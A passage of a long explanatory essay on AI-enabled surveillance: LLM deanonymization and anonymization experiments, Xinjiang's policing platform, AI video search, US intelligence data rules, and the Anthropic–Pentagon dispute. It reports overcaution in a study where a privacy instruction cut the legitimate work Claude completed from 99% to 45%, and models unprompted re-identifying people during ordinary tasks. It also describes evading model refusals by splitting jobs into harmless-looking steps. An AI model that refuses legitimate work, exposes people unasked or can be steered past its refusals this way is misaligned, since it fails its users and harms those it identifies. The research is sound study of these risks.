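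An attacker usually doesn't know how many of the people they are searching for have a match, so they can't know how many of the system's answers are false. A scammer might not care, but if a government used such a system to look for dissidents, the people it wrongly named could suffer as much as the dissidents it found.

### Cheaper detectives or better ones?

The web search for the Hacker News users cost between $1 and $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues argue that this low cost is the main change, since the system uses clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. In MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026), an executive at ShadowDragon, which sells intelligence software, similarly said the models are doing "what a competent investigator would do".

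Joan's forum account used to be fairly safe because nobody would pay a detective to spend hours identifying her. At $4 each, someone could try to identify 100,000 accounts for $400,000, which many companies and almost any government could afford. Once they had her name, they could find out more about her. Chen and colleagues built a system that takes a person's name and affiliation and compiles a profile from public sources in under ten minutes, for less than $3, with over 90% of its facts correct.

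Some evidence suggests that skill has changed too. MIT Technology Review points out that models can recognise a writer's native language, which would be hard for anyone but an expert. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers. Given only two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right person 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. Claude 4.5 was right only 53% of the time, so not every model beat the original method. An agent also examined 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006 and named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence.

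An AI agent may identify people when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one of them anonymous, and an innocent task such as finding out whether customers who write reviews spend more. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out the link in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 in up to 25%. An instruction to respect privacy brought both rates close to zero. But when a user asked about a particular customer, the same instruction cut the share of legitimate work Claude completed from 99% to 45%.

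### Rewriting text to hide the writer

Websites can make these attacks harder by limiting how much anyone can download. AI companies can also tell their models to refuse, but Lermen, in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, doubts that this will help much. Summarising a profile or ranking a list looks like ordinary work, and nobody monitors a model that an attacker runs on their own computer. The remaining defence is to change the text before publishing it.

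The usual way to anonymise text is to mask names, addresses and similar identifiers automatically. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 anonymisation tools, some based on language models, on invented texts about people with realistic American demographics. It counted a person as re-identified if a model could recover a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other traits to narrow the search to fewer than about five Americans.

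Without anonymisation, the attack succeeded on nearly every text that stated the details outright. Anonymisation tools cut this to 44% on average when the details were in a standard form, but only to 69% when they were in an unusual form, such as slang. When the text merely implied the details, the tools made little difference, lowering the rate from 32% to 28%. In a more elaborate method, one model keeps rewriting the text until another can no longer guess the traits. This cut the rate for plainly stated details to 2% when the researchers specified exactly which traits to hide, but the rate was 44% when they named only five of the fifteen.

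Wen and Li tested defences against agents that can search the web. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and the best models identified the person behind 47% to 48% of the interviews. They then tried several defences on 143 of the interviews whose subject at least one model had identified.

| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
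| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar identifiers | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

The instruction in the last row has the best score, but an attacker would leave it out. It could help if an AI company imposed it on all users, although its effects were uneven. With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but it had still found pages containing the person's name in 62% of cases. Some older models did not follow the instruction.

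The averages also understate the risk, because an attacker can try several models. After masking, 85% of the people were still identified by at least one model. This suggests that masking may not protect people in the de-identified ChatGPT logs in the copyright case, or those whose names are masked in American intelligence reports. Adding false details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the interview inaccurate, which undermines the purpose of publishing it.

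Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to remove only identifying details. Their system, AURA, uses a model with web search to list the details that might identify a speaker. It blanks those out, fills the gaps with vaguer wording, and chooses among several versions, putting privacy first. They tested it on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an agent had linked to a person or a small group. After ordinary masking, three attacking models identified between 26 and 40 of the 53. An earlier rewriting method reduced this to between 10 and 12. The best versions of AURA reduced it to between 0 and 7, while keeping 72% to 76% of the information on the paper's measure of usefulness.

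Another approach is to make the attacker's model refuse. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, combine careful anonymisation with changes designed to trigger a refusal. They report that the accuracy of attribute inference fell from around 50% to below 5% on open-source models. Such a defence may stop working if the attacker switches to a model that doesn't refuse.

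Unlike these methods, differential privacy comes with a guarantee. The version that Li and colleagues tested replaces words at random and sets a mathematical limit on how much each replacement can reveal. At the strongest setting, no attacker identified anyone, but none of the useful information survived. At a setting weak enough to keep 59% of that information, the attackers identified between 4 and 10 people. AURA kept more of the useful information, and attackers identified fewer people.

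If Joan's forum offered to anonymise her old posts, an outsider would struggle to check that it had worked. Whether a post identifies her depends on what else is public about her at the time. Some of the interviewed scientists, for example, may become identifiable when they publish the work they described. Attackers also get better models. On Wen and Li's 143 unmasked interviews, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 identified 42% of the people, and one from July 2026 identified 95%. The forum can test its rewritten posts against current models, but it can't recall copies of those posts when a better model comes out.

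## Xinjiang's predictive policing platform and AI surveillance in China

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, link the records they gather to people's national identity numbers, so they rarely need to re-identify anyone. Their main tool is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines many kinds of records on the whole population and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how it works. When the report was published, Xinjiang had 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and by credible estimates the government was holding up to a million people in "political education" camps.

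The campaign group had obtained a copy of the mobile app through which officials use the platform, and a Berlin security company, Cure53, reverse engineered it. They never logged in or connected to the servers, so they could see what the app prompted officials to record and which kinds of case it could send them, but not how the central system chose the cases.

### What the platform gathered and flagged

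Cameras and checkpoints logged where people went, "wifi sniffers" picked up the identifying addresses of their phones, and petrol stations made drivers swipe an identity card. The platform apparently also drew on electricity readings and records of parcel deliveries, including X-ray photos. Officials gathered the rest of the data in person, often during home visits that families seem to have had no right to refuse. They entered each person's height, blood type, political affiliation and religious status.

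The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. One type, people who know welding and how to make explosives, has an obvious connection with violence. But the list also included people who used an unusual amount of electricity, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", or suddenly came home after a long absence. Officials also looked for 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, Skype and many virtual private networks, which hide what someone does online.

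People could also come under suspicion because of their relatives, for instance if a relative had a new phone number. *The Karakax List*, a study of a document about 311 people from one Xinjiang county, found that every one of them had a relative who had gone abroad and not returned. All 311 had also spent time in a camp, so the document can't show how often having a relative abroad led to internment.

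### From a flag to a detention

Suppose Joan lived in Xinjiang and filled up her mother's car. The petrol station's records would show that the driver wasn't the registered owner, and the platform would send a local official an "investigative mission" with the details. The official would question Joan, choose an explanation such as "borrowed" from a menu, and record whether she seemed suspicious and whether the police should look further. The official's entries would go back to the central system.

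Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules, such as prompting an investigation when a car's driver was not its owner. Human Rights Watch couldn't tell whether the central system did anything more sophisticated, so "predictive" may overstate what it did. Much of the platform's power came from the officials who acted on its alerts. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and the platform's app scored officials on how well they did their tasks.

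Checkpoints restricted the movement of people the platform had flagged. When the system recognised someone on a list, the officer might have instructions to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that secretly read identifying numbers from people's phones. One former detainee moved around freely for a week after release, then set off an alarm at a shopping mall. The police said they updated the list every day and agreed that it would be better for the former detainee to stay at home.

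The platform also produced lists of people for officials to consider detaining. The Irish Times' *China Cables* describes a leaked bulletin from June 2017 reporting that the system flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in six days. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" centres and criminally detained another 706, together about two-thirds of the total.

Officials were under great pressure to detain people, and could be detained themselves if they seemed disloyal. This gave them good reason to mark doubtful cases as suspicious, so the feedback forms may have confirmed the system's mistakes more often than they corrected them. The two-thirds figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the platform's precision. Human Rights Watch later analysed a list of detainees from Aksu, another part of Xinjiang. It concluded, in a statement republished by the free-expression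 network IFEX, that the vast majority of people the platform flagged were in detention for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

The Chinese government says it is preventing terrorism. Xinjiang has suffered attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. In 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years. It called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that worked on them. Its embassy in London said there were no detention camps, only vocational centres for preventing terrorism.

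But most of the behaviour the app singled out has no clear connection with terrorism, and Chinese law defines extremism broadly enough to cover "abnormal" beards. People in China also have almost no way to test the government's account. The Ministry of Public Security answers only to the Communist Party and doesn't have to publish anything about its surveillance. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, procurement notices and one copy of the app.

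### How being watched changes behaviour

The platform could change what people did without sending them any messages. If people think something might get them flagged, they have a reason to avoid it, and if they don't know the rules, they may avoid anything similar too. This chilling effect is closer to coercion than to manipulation, because people can be reasoning well when they decide to keep quiet.

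Nurmuhemmet, who left Xinjiang in 2017, told Human Rights Watch that people were frightened because they didn't know which apps or websites counted as unlawful. Many others said they avoided saying anything substantial to family or neighbours or on social media. The former detainee who set off the alarm at the mall stopped going to internet cafés with a friend after setting off another alarm at a checkpoint.

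People couldn't protect themselves by withdrawing, because the 36 types also included those who had given up their smartphones and those who avoided their neighbours and seldom used the front door. A cautious person had to look normal, which presumably meant carrying a phone and talking to the neighbours.

An inaccurate system can still have this effect, but only if people believe that some behaviours are riskier than others. If detentions seemed completely random, people would have little reason to give up WhatsApp.

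The interviews show that some people changed their behaviour, but not how many or by how much. The interviewees had managed to leave Xinjiang, so their experience may not be typical. They had also faced phone searches, home visits and the threat of the camps at the same time, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the platform. According to another leaked bulletin, the authorities had curbed communication within Xinjiang and with foreign countries, partly by removing "harmful software". Deleting an app stops people from using it to call abroad whether or not they are afraid. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would need to compare similar people who differed only in whether they thought they were being watched, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that in Xinjiang.

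Attitudes elsewhere in China are mixed. ChinaFile describes a 2019 online survey in which 57% of respondents worried that facial recognition could track their whereabouts, but about two-thirds thought it had made places such as stations and campuses safer. The respondents had chosen to take part, and these figures cover their opinions, not whether they had stopped doing anything because of facial recognition.

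Better AI could extend the chilling effect to minor rules. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) imagines systems that enforce any rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, fining people on the spot. It argues that they would hold back social progress as well as personal freedom. This is a prediction, but it has some historical support. In many countries, gay relationships became legal partly because people had been breaking the law for years without getting caught.

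### Language models in policing and censorship

The app that Human Rights Watch examined dates from 2017, before the police had language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes what has changed since. In 2025 many police bureaus announced that they had added DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to their systems, often to assess risks or help dispatch officers. A county in Gansu said its version could analyse the movements of suspects. Fujian's prison service said it was using DeepSeek to map prisoners' communications and family backgrounds and to build models to predict trends. In Shanghai, an AI system that compiles evidence for prosecutors can also recommend sentences, and defence lawyers can't see or challenge the model behind it.

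Most of this information comes from the agencies' own announcements. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate, and they think the use of generative AI in city surveillance is still at an early stage.

AI already does much of the online censorship in China. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell smaller companies systems that scan posts and delete banned material within seconds. People still make the harder political and cultural judgements, as Ryan and colleagues found from more than 100 job advertisements for censors. Chatbots have their own censorship standards. Before releasing one, a company must test it with questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 covering 31 categories of risk.

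The government is also paying for models that understand Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in those languages. Commercial models handle these languages poorly because the market for them is small. Their speakers have therefore had some accidental protection from automated monitoring, which they may soon lose.

*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines leaked minutes and progress reports from Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. The company's researchers were trying to do something closer to real prediction. They were exploring whether language models could combine intercepted browsing, location histories and social ties into profiles of "harmful" people, and anticipate what those people would do next and with whom. It remains unclear how well any of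 this worked.

In 2024 the Geedge researchers discussed "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that run AI models, and moved towards older methods. Presenters at a Chinese security conference also admitted that American export restrictions had made their plans harder to carry out, according to The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*. Geedge has exported surveillance systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, but those countries don't necessarily have the predictive tools.

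The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports Anthropic's warning that China could greatly expand AI surveillance by 2028 if it keeps closing the gap in computing power. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and Benson and Goldstein are arguing for stricter export controls, so all three have reasons to emphasise what more chips would allow.

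### Cameras that answer questions

Until recently, Chinese police who wanted to find someone in recorded video had to watch the footage or already have a matching picture. With the newest products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, they can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the relevant clips. In a Financial Times investigation, *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, Olcott (2026) found local governments across the country buying AI cameras and software. Some of these systems also send alerts automatically, for example when a crowd forms or when someone lingers near a bridge and might be suicidal. People also linger near bridges for harmless reasons, and it is not known how many false alarms the police get.

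The minister of public security ordered police forces to move towards predictive policing in 2024, after a series of violent street attacks. Hikvision says its products record "the objective, real world" and automate routine manual work.

The budgets are fairly small so far. The 12 tenders Olcott examined ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district (roughly $150,000 to $1.5 million). By comparison, analysts estimate that China spent 300 billion yuan on the first generation of equipment. New cameras can cost up to three times as much as old ones, so some authorities keep the old cameras and replace only the servers that process their footage.

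These systems also may not all work together. ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and called the result "an unfinished patchwork". One county in Gansu wanted nearly 400 new cameras, but listed only five as suitable for facial recognition. Even Xinjiang's platform may have had no connection to systems elsewhere in China. When it lost track of a vehicle, officials could report that the vehicle had left Xinjiang, which a connected platform would presumably have recorded already.

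### Video search outside China

Other governments are buying similar tools. The clients of Conntour, a Tel Aviv start-up, include Israeli intelligence and Singapore's home affairs ministry, according to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). A European official, whose country uses the technology in its own cities, called it "the holy grail of surveillance" because it can search for behaviour as well as objects. An analyst could search for two men handing over a bag, or for anyone who changed clothes several times in a day.

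Companies are also developing commercial versions. Milestone, a Danish company, plans to release an AI search tool for security video by the end of 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK. Defence24's *AI powered security Europe must be ambitious* reports that Orasio, which wants European police to adopt its software, says it aims to help them make better use of footage they already have, with trained professionals making the final decisions. That is a promise about how people will use the tool, and it doesn't prevent a police force from searching for protesters. European law bans some predictive policing, but searching last week's footage for a red hat is not predictive policing.

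Anyone who breaks into a camera network can search it just as its owner can. Israel collected huge amounts of footage from Iran's traffic cameras and used AI to find patterns in the behaviour of senior officials' bodyguards. This helped it locate the meeting on 28 February 2026 at which Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, died in an attack. Russia's security services then switched off parts of the system that protects Vladimir Putin while engineers tried to isolate it from the internet. Iran's cameras were "trusted" in the engineers' sense described earlier, because their failure could harm the government that relied on them.

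Fairly simple precautions can still defeat these tools. Israel spent vast resources looking for Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, and tried to pick out his long stride in crowds. Soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone filmed him shortly before he died but did not identify him because he was wearing goggles and a scarf wrapped around his ears.

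## The US military, language models and data about Americans

American intelligence agencies also hold records on huge numbers of people they don't suspect of anything. Unlike the police in Xinjiang, they work under rules that Americans can challenge in court or ask Congress to change. But many of those rules assume that a person has to read what the agencies collect. In May 2026 the Pentagon, whose agencies include the National Security Agency (NSA), announced deals to put eight AI companies' technology on its classified networks. By then it had fallen out with another company, Anthropic, over whether a supplier could forbid the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans.

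### Three sources of records

The easiest way for an agency to get data about Americans is to buy it. Commercially available information is data that anyone, including the government, can buy from data brokers, who get some of it from phone apps. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists examples of such purchases that journalists and politicians have uncovered. It is by a legal scholar at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter surveillance laws. The military's Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history and the contents of their messages. The Pentagon acknowledges that it buys commercial data but hasn't revealed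 how much.

The second source is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect the communications of particular foreigners abroad without a warrant. The NSA starts from a target's phone number, email address or similar identifier. A special court approves the general procedures but not the individual targets, of whom there were nearly 350,000 in 2025. If Joan emails a cousin in Istanbul who is a target, the NSA collects her message too. It calls this "incidental" collection and refuses to say how much it collects this way.

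The FBI has searched databases containing Section 702 material for information about Americans millions of times. The court found "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. They included searches for people arrested during protests and checks on political donors. Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, but supporters and critics disagree about what the figures since then show, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*. The programme is useful to the government, which says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026).

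The third source, Executive Order 12333, is a presidential order that allows agencies to collect communications abroad in bulk, without choosing a target first. Under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. An American who rang home from a holiday there would have been recorded too. No court supervises this kind of collection, and the agencies don't have to publish figures about it. According to Just Security, it almost certainly brings in far more data than Section 702.

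### Why agencies can buy what they would need a warrant to demand

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution often requires the government to get a judge's warrant before it searches someone's home or papers. Courts traditionally ruled that it didn't protect records held by a third party, such as a bank or a phone company. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's past locations, because they reveal so much about the customer's life. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Court applied the same reasoning to much shorter periods, since even a brief location history can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

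Agencies hold that these rulings cover only data that the government compels a company to produce, so they need no warrant to buy data from a broker. On this reading, the government would need a warrant to make Joan's phone company reveal that she is at a cancer clinic every Tuesday, but it could buy the same information without one if her weather app had sold her location to a broker.

This view has some merit. The warrant requirement limits the government's power to force people to hand over data, and brokers sell it willingly. Advertisers and foreign spies may be able to buy the same data, so it seems odd to stop only the American government. But the Supreme Court was worried about how much the data reveals, and that doesn't change when the government pays for it. The government can also arrest people or put them on a watchlist, which advertisers can't do.

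The intelligence agencies' 2024 policy on purchased data calls for extra protection when the data is "sensitive", but doesn't say that location data counts. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, or reveals enough about their activities over time to show a "pattern of life". The agency also chooses which protections to apply. In the terms used earlier, this is close to a promise, and the public has few ways to check whether the agencies keep it.

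### How language models weaken the minimisation rules

Minimisation rules limit how long agencies keep Americans' intercepted data, who sees it and how they may search it. They apply to Section 702 data and, in a weaker form, to data collected under Executive Order 12333. Just Security argues that language models undermine three of these rules.

The retention rule requires agencies to delete most information about Americans after five years. They can keep it longer if a senior official states in writing that it serves an authorised intelligence purpose. The rule protected people partly because somebody had to read a message and think of a reason to keep it, and nobody had time to do that for most messages. A language model could write the reasons in bulk. If it produced 10,000 a day, an official reviewing them for eight hours would have less than three seconds for each. Analysts may also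 mark more material as potentially valuable because they expect a model to find something in it later.

The masking rule protects Americans who appear in intelligence reports. Joan would appear as "USP1", and an analyst who wanted her name would have to ask the agency that wrote the report, which would check whether the analyst needed it and record the decision. But a model might identify her by combining details from different reports, such as a cousin in Istanbul and a night job at a hospital, without the analyst having to request her name.

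The querying rule restricts searches for particular Americans. Analysts who look for an American named Joan in Section 702 data have to enter an identifier, such as her name or email address, and the system records it. An auditor can later ask why they were interested in her. But suppose an analyst asks a model who is organising a protest on Saturday, and Joan has written to her cousin, "I've got the banners, tell everyone to be at the fountain by six." The model can find her even though she never used the word "protest" and the analyst never typed her name. The log would show no search for Joan, although the model might have read thousands of other Americans' messages to find hers.

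The rules are weakest for bulk data. When the FBI searches for Americans in data collected under Executive Order 12333, it is bound only by a general requirement to have a "valid purpose" and obey the law, with no specific rules for querying.

Agencies could repair some of this. They could log every question put to a model and every American it names in reply, and require the same justification as when an analyst types in a name. A model could also find Americans' irrelevant messages and delete them early, which no human staff would have time to do. The weakness is therefore partly in the rules, which the agencies wrote and could rewrite. It is unclear whether they have. If the surveillance court has considered how AI affects Section 702, its analysis is still classified.

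### How much of the argument rests on experiments

The claim about masking is the best supported, by the re-identification experiments described earlier. Those experiments used forum posts and interviews, and an intelligence report may contain fewer clues. But an agency can compare the report with purchased location data and intercepted messages, which the researchers didn't have.

The claim about querying has some support too. Models can find text by its meaning, and studies show they can infer people's political views from writing that doesn't state them. But nobody outside the government has tested the models on a real intelligence database, and the protest example is a thought experiment.

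The prediction about retention assumes that officials would sign whatever a model gave them, and that analysts would keep more data if they had a model to read it. Both assumptions are plausible, given how often the FBI ignored simpler rules, but no experiment has tested them.

Just Security also argues that the models are unreliable, which would add to the false alarms that any search of a whole population produces. It cites a study in which five models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. An analyst may also fear being blamed for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. Some errors are easy to catch. If a model flags Joan, for example, the analyst can check her message about the banners. Predictions are harder to check. If a model flags someone as a threat and that person never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or the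 person may have changed their mind.

It is also unclear how far the military would use these tools on Americans. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Today's agencies need a foreign intelligence purpose for such monitoring. The Trump administration's designation of some foreign groups as terrorist organisations could create an opening to investigate Americans with even slight connections to them, though this doesn't show that the government has done so.

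### Anthropic's two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always forbade its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon didn't treat these terms as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

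That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to deal with. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon's technology chief replied that no extra restriction was needed because law and Pentagon policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. This doesn't answer Amodei,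 because the Pentagon doesn't count its data purchases as mass surveillance, and Anthropic wanted to forbid some things that the law probably permits.

Hegseth's main objection was that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Even if such calls were rare, a commander would understandably not want to wait for one. Voters also have no way to remove Amodei, as they do with a president.

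These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei offered to help it switch. They are weaker reasons to force Anthropic to sell on the Pentagon's terms. If no supplier can set limits, the only limits left are laws that the government interprets for itself, often in secret.

### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

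The formal designation followed in early March. One of the two laws that Hegseth used defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon had previously described such adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that the company had been "increasingly hostile" in the press.

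The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). It needed two because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and a challenge under the second goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In the California case, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the government appealed, according to Anthropic's brief in the other case (2026).

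On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had not given it a fair chance to respond before imposing the measures. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a "backdoor" into the military's copies of Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic.

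The government's conduct made this hard to believe. On 4 March, a day after the date on the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and the NSA reportedly began using it. Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

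The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

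According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

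The courts applied different laws and focused on different dangers. Lin considered whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it, and found no evidence that it could. The D.C. Circuit was concerned about what Anthropic had built into the model beforehand. Both may be right, since a model can be trained to refuse some orders before delivery even if nobody can alter it remotely afterwards.

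The Pentagon tests new models before using them, which should catch some unwanted refusals. But government lawyers argued that models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that D.C. Circuit judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Models from every supplier are difficult to evaluate for this reason, including those from suppliers the Pentagon has chosen.

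Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, observers expected the government to appeal against the August ruling too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems.

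### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the measures against Anthropic. The Pentagon's announcement in May covered OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection. The Pentagon described the purpose as "lawful operational use". Most of these companies seem to have accepted its view that existing law is enough. OpenAI and some others say their agreements ban mass domestic surveillance.

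How much such a ban achieves depends on its definitions. Suppose the Pentagon bought the location history of every phone in Ohio and asked a model which owners were likely to attend a protest. Most people would call that mass surveillance, but the Pentagon might call it analysis of commercially available information, which the ban wouldn't cover. The ban might also not cover analysis of Americans' emails that the NSA collected while watching foreigners.

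Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the government used in court. OpenAI had just won business that his own company was losing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because they would need to know both what the contracts allow and how the Pentagon uses the models.

### Could a supplier detect a breach?

If the Pentagon had kept Anthropic's terms and an analyst had then used Claude to search Americans' messages for protesters, Anthropic would probably not have known. Lin found that the terms were "a purely contractual limit" which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Once Anthropic hands over the model, it can't see the military's requests, alter the model or switch it off. The version of Claude for national security users includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic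 can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

This weakens both sides' arguments. Anthropic couldn't have sabotaged an operation in the way Michael feared in his memo, but it also couldn't have checked that the Pentagon was keeping to the terms Anthropic had fought for. It would have had to trust the Pentagon, as Joan has to trust her assistant.

Anthropic might still have heard about a breach from a whistleblower, a journalist or a contractor. In a similar case, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still listed the episode in his memo as evidence of hostility. A supplier that wants to keep its contracts may therefore decide not to ask how the military uses its product.

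Claude's training offers a different kind of protection. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to compile lists of protesters, the model keeps that training on the classified network, and the protection doesn't depend on anyone reporting a breach. As with the refusals discussed earlier, though, an analyst could get round it by dividing the job into steps that look innocent. Claude can't easily tell whether the messages belong to Americans, or whether the analyst has a lawful reason to read them. If it refuses too often, it causes the failures that worried the D.C. Circuit.

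An inspector with a security clearance and access to the logs would be in a much better position than the supplier. The surveillance court or a congressional committee could appoint one. The logs would have to show which Americans the model had examined or named, but the present querying rule requires only a record of what the analyst typed. Technical proof of the kind Apple tries to give its users might help to show that nobody had tampered with the logging software, but it couldn't show whether an analyst had a good reason for asking a question.

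### The law in December 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. Lawmakers had long disagreed about reform, and some also objected to a nomination for an intelligence post. But the surveillance continues because the special court had already approved the programme's procedures for another year. That approval lasts until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*.

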